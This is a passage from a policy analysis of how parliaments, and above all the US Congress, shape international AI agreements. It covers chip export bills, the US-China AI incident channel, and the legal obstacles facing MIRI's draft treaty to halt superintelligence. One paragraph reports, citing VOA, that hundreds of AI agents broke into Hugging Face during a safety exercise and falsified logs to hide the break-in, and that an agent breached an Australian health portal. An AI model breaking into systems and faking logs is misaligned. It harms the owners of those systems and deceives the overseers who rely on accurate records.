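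Asking to wait for the Court did not help ACTA's supporters in 2012 or the Mercosur deal's opponents in 2026. ACTA's supporters lost the vote on waiting, and the Mercosur deal took effect while the Court's ruling was pending.

### Taiwan's services agreement with China

In June 2013, Taiwan and China signed an agreement under which Taiwan would open 64 service industries to Chinese companies and China would open 80 to Taiwanese companies. President Ma Ying-jeou's party, the Kuomintang, held a majority in Taiwan's legislature. After complaints that the government had negotiated in secret, the legislature's parties agreed to review the text clause by clause.

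On 17 March 2014 a Kuomintang committee chair announced, in about 30 seconds, that the review was over. He relied on a rule that treats executive orders as reviewed if a committee takes longer than three months. The next evening students broke into the legislative chamber and occupied it until 10 April, in a protest that became known as the Sunflower Movement. The speaker, Wang Jin-pyng, also belonged to the Kuomintang, but Ma had tried to expel him from the party the previous September. On 6 April Wang promised not to call cross-party talks on the agreement until the legislature had passed a law on supervising agreements with China. When Ma left office in 2016, the legislature had not passed that law or voted on the agreement.

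Taiwan's legislature later went further on political agreements with China, setting a much harder test than the US Senate's. Under a 2019 law, three-quarters of the legislators present must approve before talks start and again after they finish, and more than half of all eligible voters must then approve in a referendum.

### Why most governments still win

Party discipline is the main reason parliaments rarely reject their own government's agreements. Members of a governing party who vote one down may bring the government down or lose their party's support. Britain's Brexit votes illustrate this. Theresa May led a minority government, and in December 2017 rebels in her party helped amend a Brexit bill to require Commons approval of the withdrawal agreement. The bill became law in June 2018, and the Commons rejected the agreement three times in early 2019, the first time by 432 to 202. Boris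 Johnson won a majority of 80 seats in December 2019, and MPs then backed the bill for a revised agreement by 358 to 234. Johnson had changed the terms for Northern Ireland, but the new majority mattered more.

The same reasoning explains the exceptions in Brussels and Namur, the Walloon capital. The European Parliament does not have to keep a government in office, and its majorities change from one vote to the next, so its members can reject an agreement as freely as American legislators can. Magnette's Socialists governed Wallonia but were in opposition in the federal parliament, so Belgium had its own form of divided government.

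The size of the required majority also matters. The European Parliament approved CETA in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254, or 62 per cent of the votes cast, so the agreement would have failed under the US Senate's two-thirds rule. The disability convention that 61 senators supported in 2012 would have passed under the European Parliament's simple-majority rule. Requiring unanimity among the 27 EU countries is formally stricter than either rule, but provisional application lets the EU put most of a trade agreement into effect without unanimity.

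Referendums can overturn a parliament's decision. In April 2016, 61 per cent of Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine, on a turnout of 32 per cent. The vote was advisory, and the Dutch parliament had already approved the agreement. EU leaders responded with a statement that the agreement did not promise Ukraine membership, and the Netherlands ratified it in 2017. As with CETA, the objections led to an interpretive statement but no change to the agreement's text.

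An agreement that limited AI development would probably take the slower European route. The EU has its own law on AI, but national security remains the responsibility of its member countries. If the agreement covered military systems, all 27 would probably have to ratify it, and only the civilian part could be applied provisionally.

### Who can block an agreement in China

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members, the power to decide whether to ratify important treaties, including political treaties and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee's votes are not entirely a formality. In April 1999, a bill on road taxes fell one vote short of the majority it needed. But the Communist Party's leaders decide which treaties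 come forward and how quickly. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998, and it has ratified neither. Foreign governments have little reason to blame the committee for these delays, or to expect it to defy the leadership on an AI agreement.

Opposition comes instead from inside the state, usually out of public view. During China's talks on joining the World Trade Organization, Premier Zhu Rongji offered in April 1999 to let foreign companies own up to 51 per cent of some telecoms services. President Clinton did not accept the offer, and ministries that protected domestic firms criticised Zhu on his return. The minister responsible for telecoms reportedly offered to resign. The agreement the two countries reached that November set the limit at 50 per cent. The change was small, but the US Senate extracts the same kind of concession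 from foreign governments.

The army's influence is harder to trace. China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed the test ban. The leadership had apparently let its weapons designers finish their programme first. The armed forces might similarly want time to complete certain AI systems before limits applied, or an exemption from the limits.

Provinces and companies have less say over what China signs, but they can prevent it from keeping its promises. Putnam's broad idea of approval at home includes this stage. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year halt to work on superintelligence, enforced in each country by a regulator independent of politicians. Several features of Chinese government would make that difficult:

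- **Regulators answer to the Party.** In November 2020 the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin, after its founder had criticised China's financial regulators.
- **Local officials protect local industry.** During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Cities and provinces now compete for AI laboratories and data centres in much the same way.
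- **Companies look for ways around rules.** A laboratory could train several models, each below a legal limit on computing power, and then combine them.

These problems are not unique to China, and the evidence comes from other industries. The Ant case suggests that Beijing can stop a powerful company within days if it wants to. Enforcement against polluters improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams. China's civil nuclear regulators work with international inspectors, although they are not independent of the Party. An AI agreement could likewise use central inspectors and foreign observers.

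A larger risk is that the leadership changes its mind. The threat of losing imported chips gives China a reason to comply while it depends on them, but that reason weakens as its own chips improve. China's legislature could not hold the leadership to the agreement. While American senators publish their objections, foreign negotiators might learn of a Chinese ministry's only when the government withdraws an offer or fails to carry out what it signed.

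## What Congress has done about AI agreements so far

Since 2024 the United States has agreed to several international arrangements on AI, and Presidents made all of them without a vote in Congress.

| Arrangement | What the United States agreed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with Britain, April 2024 | Align the two countries' methods for evaluating AI models | A memorandum of understanding, a form governments normally use for non-binding commitments |
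| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Respect human rights and democratic values when using AI | Binding on countries that ratify; the United States signed |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | Exchange views on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents | Political commitment |
| Understanding with China on military AI, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Political commitment |

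Some members of Congress have tried to get the President to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China, and many have tried to stop the President from offering China advanced chips.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI in 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States took part as an observer without a vote. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that American and European Commission officials dominated the talks nonetheless.

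The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly to distinguish themselves from China. But Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, so American negotiators had no comprehensive law to guide them and could promise only what existing law allowed. They therefore argued for general principles and for a treaty that covered only governments' own use of AI.

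European negotiators preferred a looser treaty that more countries would join. They could accept one because the EU was passing its own AI Act, and a country that complied with the Act would also satisfy the convention. Campaign groups warned that without enforceable rights the convention would be little more than a declaration. The final text exempts uses of AI for national security and most private companies' activities, and Hoxtell expects these exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

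Congress affected this treaty by not legislating on AI. American negotiators fitted the treaty to existing law, as they had the Paris Agreement. With Paris they were avoiding a Senate they knew was hostile, while in the AI talks they were trying not to get ahead of an undecided Congress. An American AI law, even a strict one, might have led to a stronger treaty by giving the negotiators domestic rules to offer.

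Signing the convention did not bind the United States. To join it, a President could send it to the Senate as a treaty or try to accept it as an executive agreement, arguing that agencies could carry out its general commitments under their existing powers. That argument would be easier to make for this convention than for one that regulated AI companies directly.

### Senator Cruz's complaint

In a November 2024 letter to the Attorney General, Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to both the convention and the memorandum with Britain. He wrote mainly to ask the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent before lobbying in Washington.

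The letter said that the administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU "despite having been given no such explicit direction from Congress". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* also quotes the complaint that the administration had neither given Congress the memorandum nor submitted the convention to the Senate. Cruz feared that such arrangements would extend European rules to American companies and leave the United States behind China.

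Parts of the legal complaint were weak. The executive can make non-binding commitments without Congress's direction. Cruz was also writing less than three months after the convention opened for signature, and Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents have taken 1.8 years on average to send multilateral treaties to the Senate. The complaint about the memorandum was stronger, because Congress had recently required the executive to report significant non-binding instruments, though officials might have judged this one too technical to need reporting.

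The letter also shows how an opponent can use the lack of a statute. Cruz treated it as a reason not to hold the talks at all, while Hoxtell's interviewees described it as a reason for American caution in them.

### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi was more cautious and called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

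The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

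The US and Chinese governments each announced the result in their own words. The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, but the White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government wrote of AI. The White House had announced that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term. Negotiators would have had to settle this difference in a treaty, which needs a single agreed text.

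The announcements left larger questions open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an attack using AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

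Recent events had made the need for a U.S.-China channel less theoretical. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The Australian government later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. If agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, American officials would want a quick way to explain that it was not a deliberate attack.

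The President could agree to all this alone, since it commits the United States only to talk, but making the channel work may still require Congress to act. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Without a reporting requirement, American officials could warn China only about incidents that companies chose to disclose or that the officials discovered themselves.

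A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could help. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was revising it in November to expand the reporting of safety incidents. The bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The channel would still exist without a reporting law, but American officials would have less information to share through it.

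### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second description is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small operation, or in a large one that a person had already ordered.

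The difference matters because the American armed forces are expanding their use of such weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

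Congress may have trouble obtaining anything to examine. If the understanding is only what the two leaders told each other, the law on reporting agreements may not cover it, because that law has no explicit rule for non-binding oral commitments. If the Defense Department later writes down the details with its Chinese counterpart, the department's exemption could keep that text from Congress too.

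Legislators could instead put the principle into American law. In June, Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to preserve human accountability, judgment and skill as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November. Such a law would outlast the President who made the promise. It would also apply to the American armed forces even if China broke its promise, so senators who doubt that anyone can check Chinese compliance would probably oppose a strict version.

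In September Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, but in November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Chan had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and none was announced there.

### Members who want a formal agreement

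On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking for more than a dialogue. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement on the development, testing and use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, was among those who signed. The senators wanted the talks to cover:

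- standards for developing and testing models;
- oversight and monitoring of models;
- human control over autonomous systems;
- technical means of verifying that each side keeps the agreement.

They argued that rules made by the United States and China would become the standard for the rest of the world.

It is hard to credit the letter with the outcome, because it cites press reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI with Xi. The summit also produced only the dialogue, without standards or verification. Seventeen senators are half the 34 needed to block a treaty and about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve one. A larger group would give the President a better idea of whether a formal agreement could pass.

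The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much more drastic bill. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team.

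A central argument against restrictions like these is that China would continue while the United States slowed down. Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require the two countries to cooperate, and compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Senate approved that treaty by 93 votes to 5, which helps Sanders's case. But Reagan wanted the treaty, whereas Trump was resisting calls for more government oversight when the bill appeared, which weakens the comparison.

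The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, which Republicans control. Its supporters can show foreign governments that some American legislators would accept far stricter limits than the President has discussed, but they cannot show that a majority would.

### The chips a President might trade

While Cantwell and colleagues asked for an agreement with China, other senators tried to limit what Trump could offer in one. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump at a press conference on 23 September of having "negotiated away our export controls". According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China.

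The dispute began with the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for AI data centres. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. Within weeks the administration allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

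Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. Chinese companies ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter.

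#### Thirty days to block a licence

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, soon after the H200 decision. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) applies to chips for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It sets out this procedure:

1. At least 30 days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department sends the application to one House and one Senate committee.
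2. The department certifies that the buyer will not support its country's military, intelligence or surveillance work, directly or indirectly.
3. It also certifies that the sale will not leave American buyers short of chips or harm the American lead in computing power.
4. Congress has 30 days to enact a joint resolution that blocks the licence.

FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, compares this process with the review of arms sales that Congress has used since 1976. The two share a weakness, since a President can veto the resolution, as Trump did with resolutions on arms sales in 2019.

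The time limit makes a block even less likely. The resolution has to become law within the 30 days, and the President can take up to ten of those days, not counting Sundays, to veto it. Unlike the Iran review act of 2015, the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, does not extend the waiting period after a veto, so the department could issue the licence while Congress was still trying to override it.

Other parts of the bill have more force. It would cancel existing licences and stop new ones until the administration had given Congress a strategy on chip exports. The certifications could also be an obstacle. Chinese law can require companies to help the security services, and an official would have to explain why a buyer would never help them. But the administration would be certifying its own decision, and it ignored similar duties under the Iran act in June 2026.

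A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A Senate version followed on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026).

In June Mast offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the 30-day review and also requires the department to refuse every licence for the most powerful chips. Congress would no longer need to win a vote to block each sale of those chips, and the President would need a new law to allow one. The defence bill that the House passed contained nothing comparable.

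#### The 2027 defence bill

The bills gained support in November because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the company's board. Huang denied ever believing that the woman was a spy. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

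On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the final defence bill for 2027. His was the last approval needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which relies on people familiar with the negotiations.

| Bill | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | It would give Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, a protected home market |
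| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or similar monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | Foreign buyers would trust American products less |
| MATCH Act | Have officials negotiate with allies over exports of chipmaking equipment, then apply American controls to foreign companies | The Dutch government objects on behalf of ASML, which makes such equipment |

The final text was still unpublished on 4 December, and accounts of it differ. Eastland describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. Both could be roughly right, because the ban in Mast's June version had no end date but the Commerce Department could change the definition of the banned chips after a fixed period. It is also unclear whether the 30-day review will survive in its original form.

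Trump will probably sign the bill if it passes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that the President wants the defence spending and money for the Iran war too much to refuse. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would write his current policy into law. The bill has to pass both houses, but Eastland notes that Congress has approved a defence bill every year for half a century.

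#### What the chip bills would do to diplomacy

A ban written into law would reduce what a President could offer China in return for limits on AI. The Business Times calls chip controls an "executive bargaining chip" that the bills would take away. Presidents could still offer the H200, subject to whatever review Congress adopts, but Chinese companies have shown little interest in it. They would probably value Blackwell chips more, and only Congress could then allow those to be sold to China.

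Supporters can answer that a President who cannot sell the chips is also under less pressure to sell them, which is Schelling's argument about tied hands. A ban would slow China's progress whether or not the two countries reached an agreement. The risk is that China sees nothing to gain from an agreement. The Chinese government said earlier in 2026 that the measures would "severely undermine" international trade, and if it expects the ban to last, it has good reason to develop its own chips faster.

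The MATCH Act uses a different method, which Congress could copy for AI agreements. Presidents treat orders to negotiate as non-binding, so the bill would apply American controls to allies' companies if their governments do not act. This gives the Dutch and Japanese governments a reason to bargain and makes it harder for American officials to let the talks stall. The pressure works because the allies' companies depend on American technology and markets, and it would be less effective against China.

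### Compared with Byrd-Hagel

None of these measures does for AI what the Byrd-Hagel resolution did for climate change in 1997, when the full Senate voted on which terms it would refuse in an agreement still under negotiation. Cantwell and colleagues' letter urges the President to make an agreement with China but states no condition for the Senate's consent. Cruz's letter opposes coordination with foreign governments, but it comes from one senator and concerns Europe. The chip bills have wide support and would bind the President, but they restrict what the United States may sell and set no limits on the agreements it may sign.

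Chinese negotiators can infer from the committee votes on the chip bills that legislators in both parties would probably resist a deal that traded advanced chips for Chinese restraint. The votes don't show how strict a limit on American AI development those legislators would accept.

A resolution supporting an AI treaty only on the condition that China accept the same limits as the United States would probably pass easily, because both supporters and opponents of a treaty could vote for it. As in 1997, the vote would be a poor guide to how many senators would approve a treaty that met that condition.

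## How a binding limit on AI development would fare in Congress

Neither the United States nor China has published a draft of a binding limit on AI, so the best available test case is a text written outside government. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a draft agreement with fifteen articles. The institute believes artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. Members of both houses of Congress have asked MIRI which laws would help, according to its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that no government has the political will to adopt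 the text today.

### What the draft requires

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the computation that creates or changes an AI model. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Companies could keep running their existing models.

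These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a cluster of that size as typical of a well-funded university laboratory, so such a laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's signature for an eight-day run.

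Three further sets of rules support the training limits:

- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. It also tracks new chips from the factory onwards.
- **Research.** Each country bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, training cheaper or AI chips more efficient.
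- **Verification.** Inspectors watch how the declared chips are used, and operators switch off any that inspectors can't check. Each country also accepts up to 20 challenge inspections a year at suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours.

A Coalition Technical Body would manage the system under an Executive Council. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus. As a last resort, a country could sabotage or bomb a facility where someone was trying to build superintelligence.

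### What a President could do without Congress

Existing law gives a President considerable power over exports but little over what American companies do with their own computers. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable it, according to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so it can apply to laboratories that employ foreign researchers.

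In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report their largest training runs. A study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that the Act did not authorise parts of the order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ordering companies to stop training would be harder to defend. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills, even during a war, because no law allowed it.

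| Provision | What existing law allows | Is a new statute needed? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Limits on the government's own models and some contractors | Yes | 41 senators, a House majority or a veto |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Possibly reports, but not a foreign inspector's veto | Yes | The same, and companies in court |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | Voluntary arrangements | Yes, with money | The same, and chip owners in court |
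| Tracking chips | Controls on exports | For production and sales at home | Congress; governments in Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| Research limits | Export licences and secrecy orders on patents | Yes | Courts, on free speech grounds |
| Inspections and interviews | Visits with the owner's consent | Yes | Judges who refuse warrants |
| Force against a violator | Whatever the President may do as commander-in-chief | For a sustained campaign | Congress, by refusing authority or money |

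Taiwan is on this list because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear inspections, which rest on an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. But Taiwan's legislature would find it much harder to accept an AI body that China half controlled.

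The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar is the closest thing in Congress to an implementing law. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, it would make it American policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence and would dissolve companies that broke its rules. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is ten times the draft's limit, and the bill's pause on advanced AI is only temporary, so Congress would have to tighten the bill considerably to carry out the draft. Three Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, have introduced their own bill on AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, so supporters of limits would first have to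 agree on a text.

### Warrants, trade secrets and compensation

Suppose that China suspects a data centre in Texas of a violation, the Executive Council calls for an inspection, and the owner refuses entry. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects, although a judge may issue one for a routine visit without evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, the Senate could insist on a criminal warrant, as it did for chemical weapons, and the 24-hour deadline would leave little time to get one.

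The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it listed only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring data centres to hold a licence and making inspection a condition of it. Scher and colleagues point out that the federal government already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. A licence would not help with the secret data centres that challenge inspections are meant to find, because their owners would never have applied for one.

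The draft could also expose trade secrets. Companies would show inspectors their training code and data and, on request, hand over copies of the model itself. Inspectors could not remove data from the site, and the technical body would have to protect confidential information. But another clause requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, which, read literally, includes the models. It is hard to imagine 67 senators voting for this clause, and negotiators would have to remove or narrow it before the rest of the draft could pass.

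Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, so Congress would have to permit any sharing of them. It might also have to compensate the owners. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government owes compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company that hands over information knowing the government may share it has a weaker claim to compensation.

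The Fifth Amendment also requires payment when the government takes physical possession of someone's goods. Under the draft, private companies could keep their chips, and owners of small clusters would use theirs remotely after the chips were moved. Courts have been less willing to order payment for rules that only limit how owners use their property. Even so, companies would sue if inspectors made them switch off machines they had bought legally. At the 2025 price, the chips in a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. Congress would have to fund any compensation, so the House would control part of the agreement even if the President submitted it as a treaty.

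The research limits are the most vulnerable to a court challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. The closest precedent for requiring research to be kept secret is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovers it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe how the hydrogen bomb works. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of proposals to license models and classify AI research, concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. A rule against training models above a certain size is therefore more likely to survive in court than a rule against publishing a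 better method.

### What a treaty adds to federal power

Opponents might argue that the Constitution leaves some of this activity to the states. In *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case on migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that a valid treaty can let Congress regulate things it otherwise could not. An AI agreement would rarely need to rely on the treaty power, because chips, cloud computing and AI services cross state lines and Congress can already regulate interstate commerce. In 2005 the Court let Congress use its commerce power to ban even home-grown medical cannabis. The treaty power might matter for regulating a researcher who develops a better training method at home and never intends to sell it.

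The Court came close to limiting *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had put toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman having an affair with Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to reach such a local crime. The other three thought the law was unconstitutional as applied to Bond. The drafters of an AI law can protect it from a similarly narrow reading by stating plainly that it covers universities, hobbyists and small clusters.

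A treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), so adopting the limit by treaty would not solve the problems with searches, speech and compensation.

Changes to the limits after ratification are another weak point. The technical body's director could change the training limits immediately for 30 days, and permanently if neither government objected. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce similar later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol as law. Congress could fix this by having a federal agency adopt each new limit, though that would slow changes somewhat.

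### One text, three routes

The table shows how the same agreement would fare as a treaty, a statute and a political commitment. The figures for Republican votes are the number needed in 2027 if every senator votes and all 56 Democrats are in favor.

| | Article II treaty | Congressional-executive agreement | Non-binding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to accept it | 67 senators | House majority and 60 senators | None |
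| Votes to carry it out | House majority and 60 senators | The same bill can do both | None, but only existing powers |
| Republican senators needed | 11, then 4 for the law | 4 | 0 |
| Time from signature | 8 months (New START) to over 4 years (chemical weapons), plus the law | 4 months (the 1972 missile agreement) to about 5 years (Colombia) | Days or weeks |
| If a new President opposes it | The President can probably leave, but the law stays | The President may be able to leave, but the law stays | It lapses |

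A treaty is the hardest route because it requires almost everything the statute does, plus the votes of 67 senators. However, it would slightly expand federal power under *Missouri v. Holland*, and it fits the Senate's view that arms limits belong in treaties. Either a treaty or a statute would satisfy the armaments provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act if a court applied that provision to AI.

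An Article II treaty offers little extra durability. Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, but only Congress can repeal a statute. A law that capped AI training in the United States would still bind American companies after a President abandoned the agreement, unless Congress had written the law to expire with it. Some senators would want that provision so that American companies would not remain bound after China was free of the limits. Congress could also forbid unilateral withdrawal, as it did for NATO.

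The draft's exit clause goes much further. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or destroy them. This might deter a President from leaving, but it might equally deter senators from voting to join.

If the draft were non-binding, it would lose most of its content. The two governments could still limit exports, restrict their own military projects and warn each other about any large training runs that companies reported to them. American companies could promise to stay under the cap, as leading AI executives promised other safety measures in a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), this accord relies largely on internal and external auditors. If a company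 refused to make the promise, China would have no assurance that it would stay under the cap.

A weak instrument may still be a useful start. MIRI suggests beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then adding secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. The President could do most of this alone, and the incident channel agreed in September already covers a small part of it. Congress becomes essential at the next stage, when the two countries negotiate limits and test whether inspectors can check them.

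### Conditions a sceptical Senate would probably set

The Senate's earlier demands on climate and weapons suggest what it would ask of an AI agreement. A resolution passed during the talks might say that the Senate will not consent unless:

1. China accepts the same limits over the same period.
2. Inspectors have shown that they can detect cheating before the American limits begin.
3. The limits will not seriously harm the US economy.
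4. The Senate votes on every later amendment.
5. Nothing in the agreement authorises force or prevents the United States from answering an attack.
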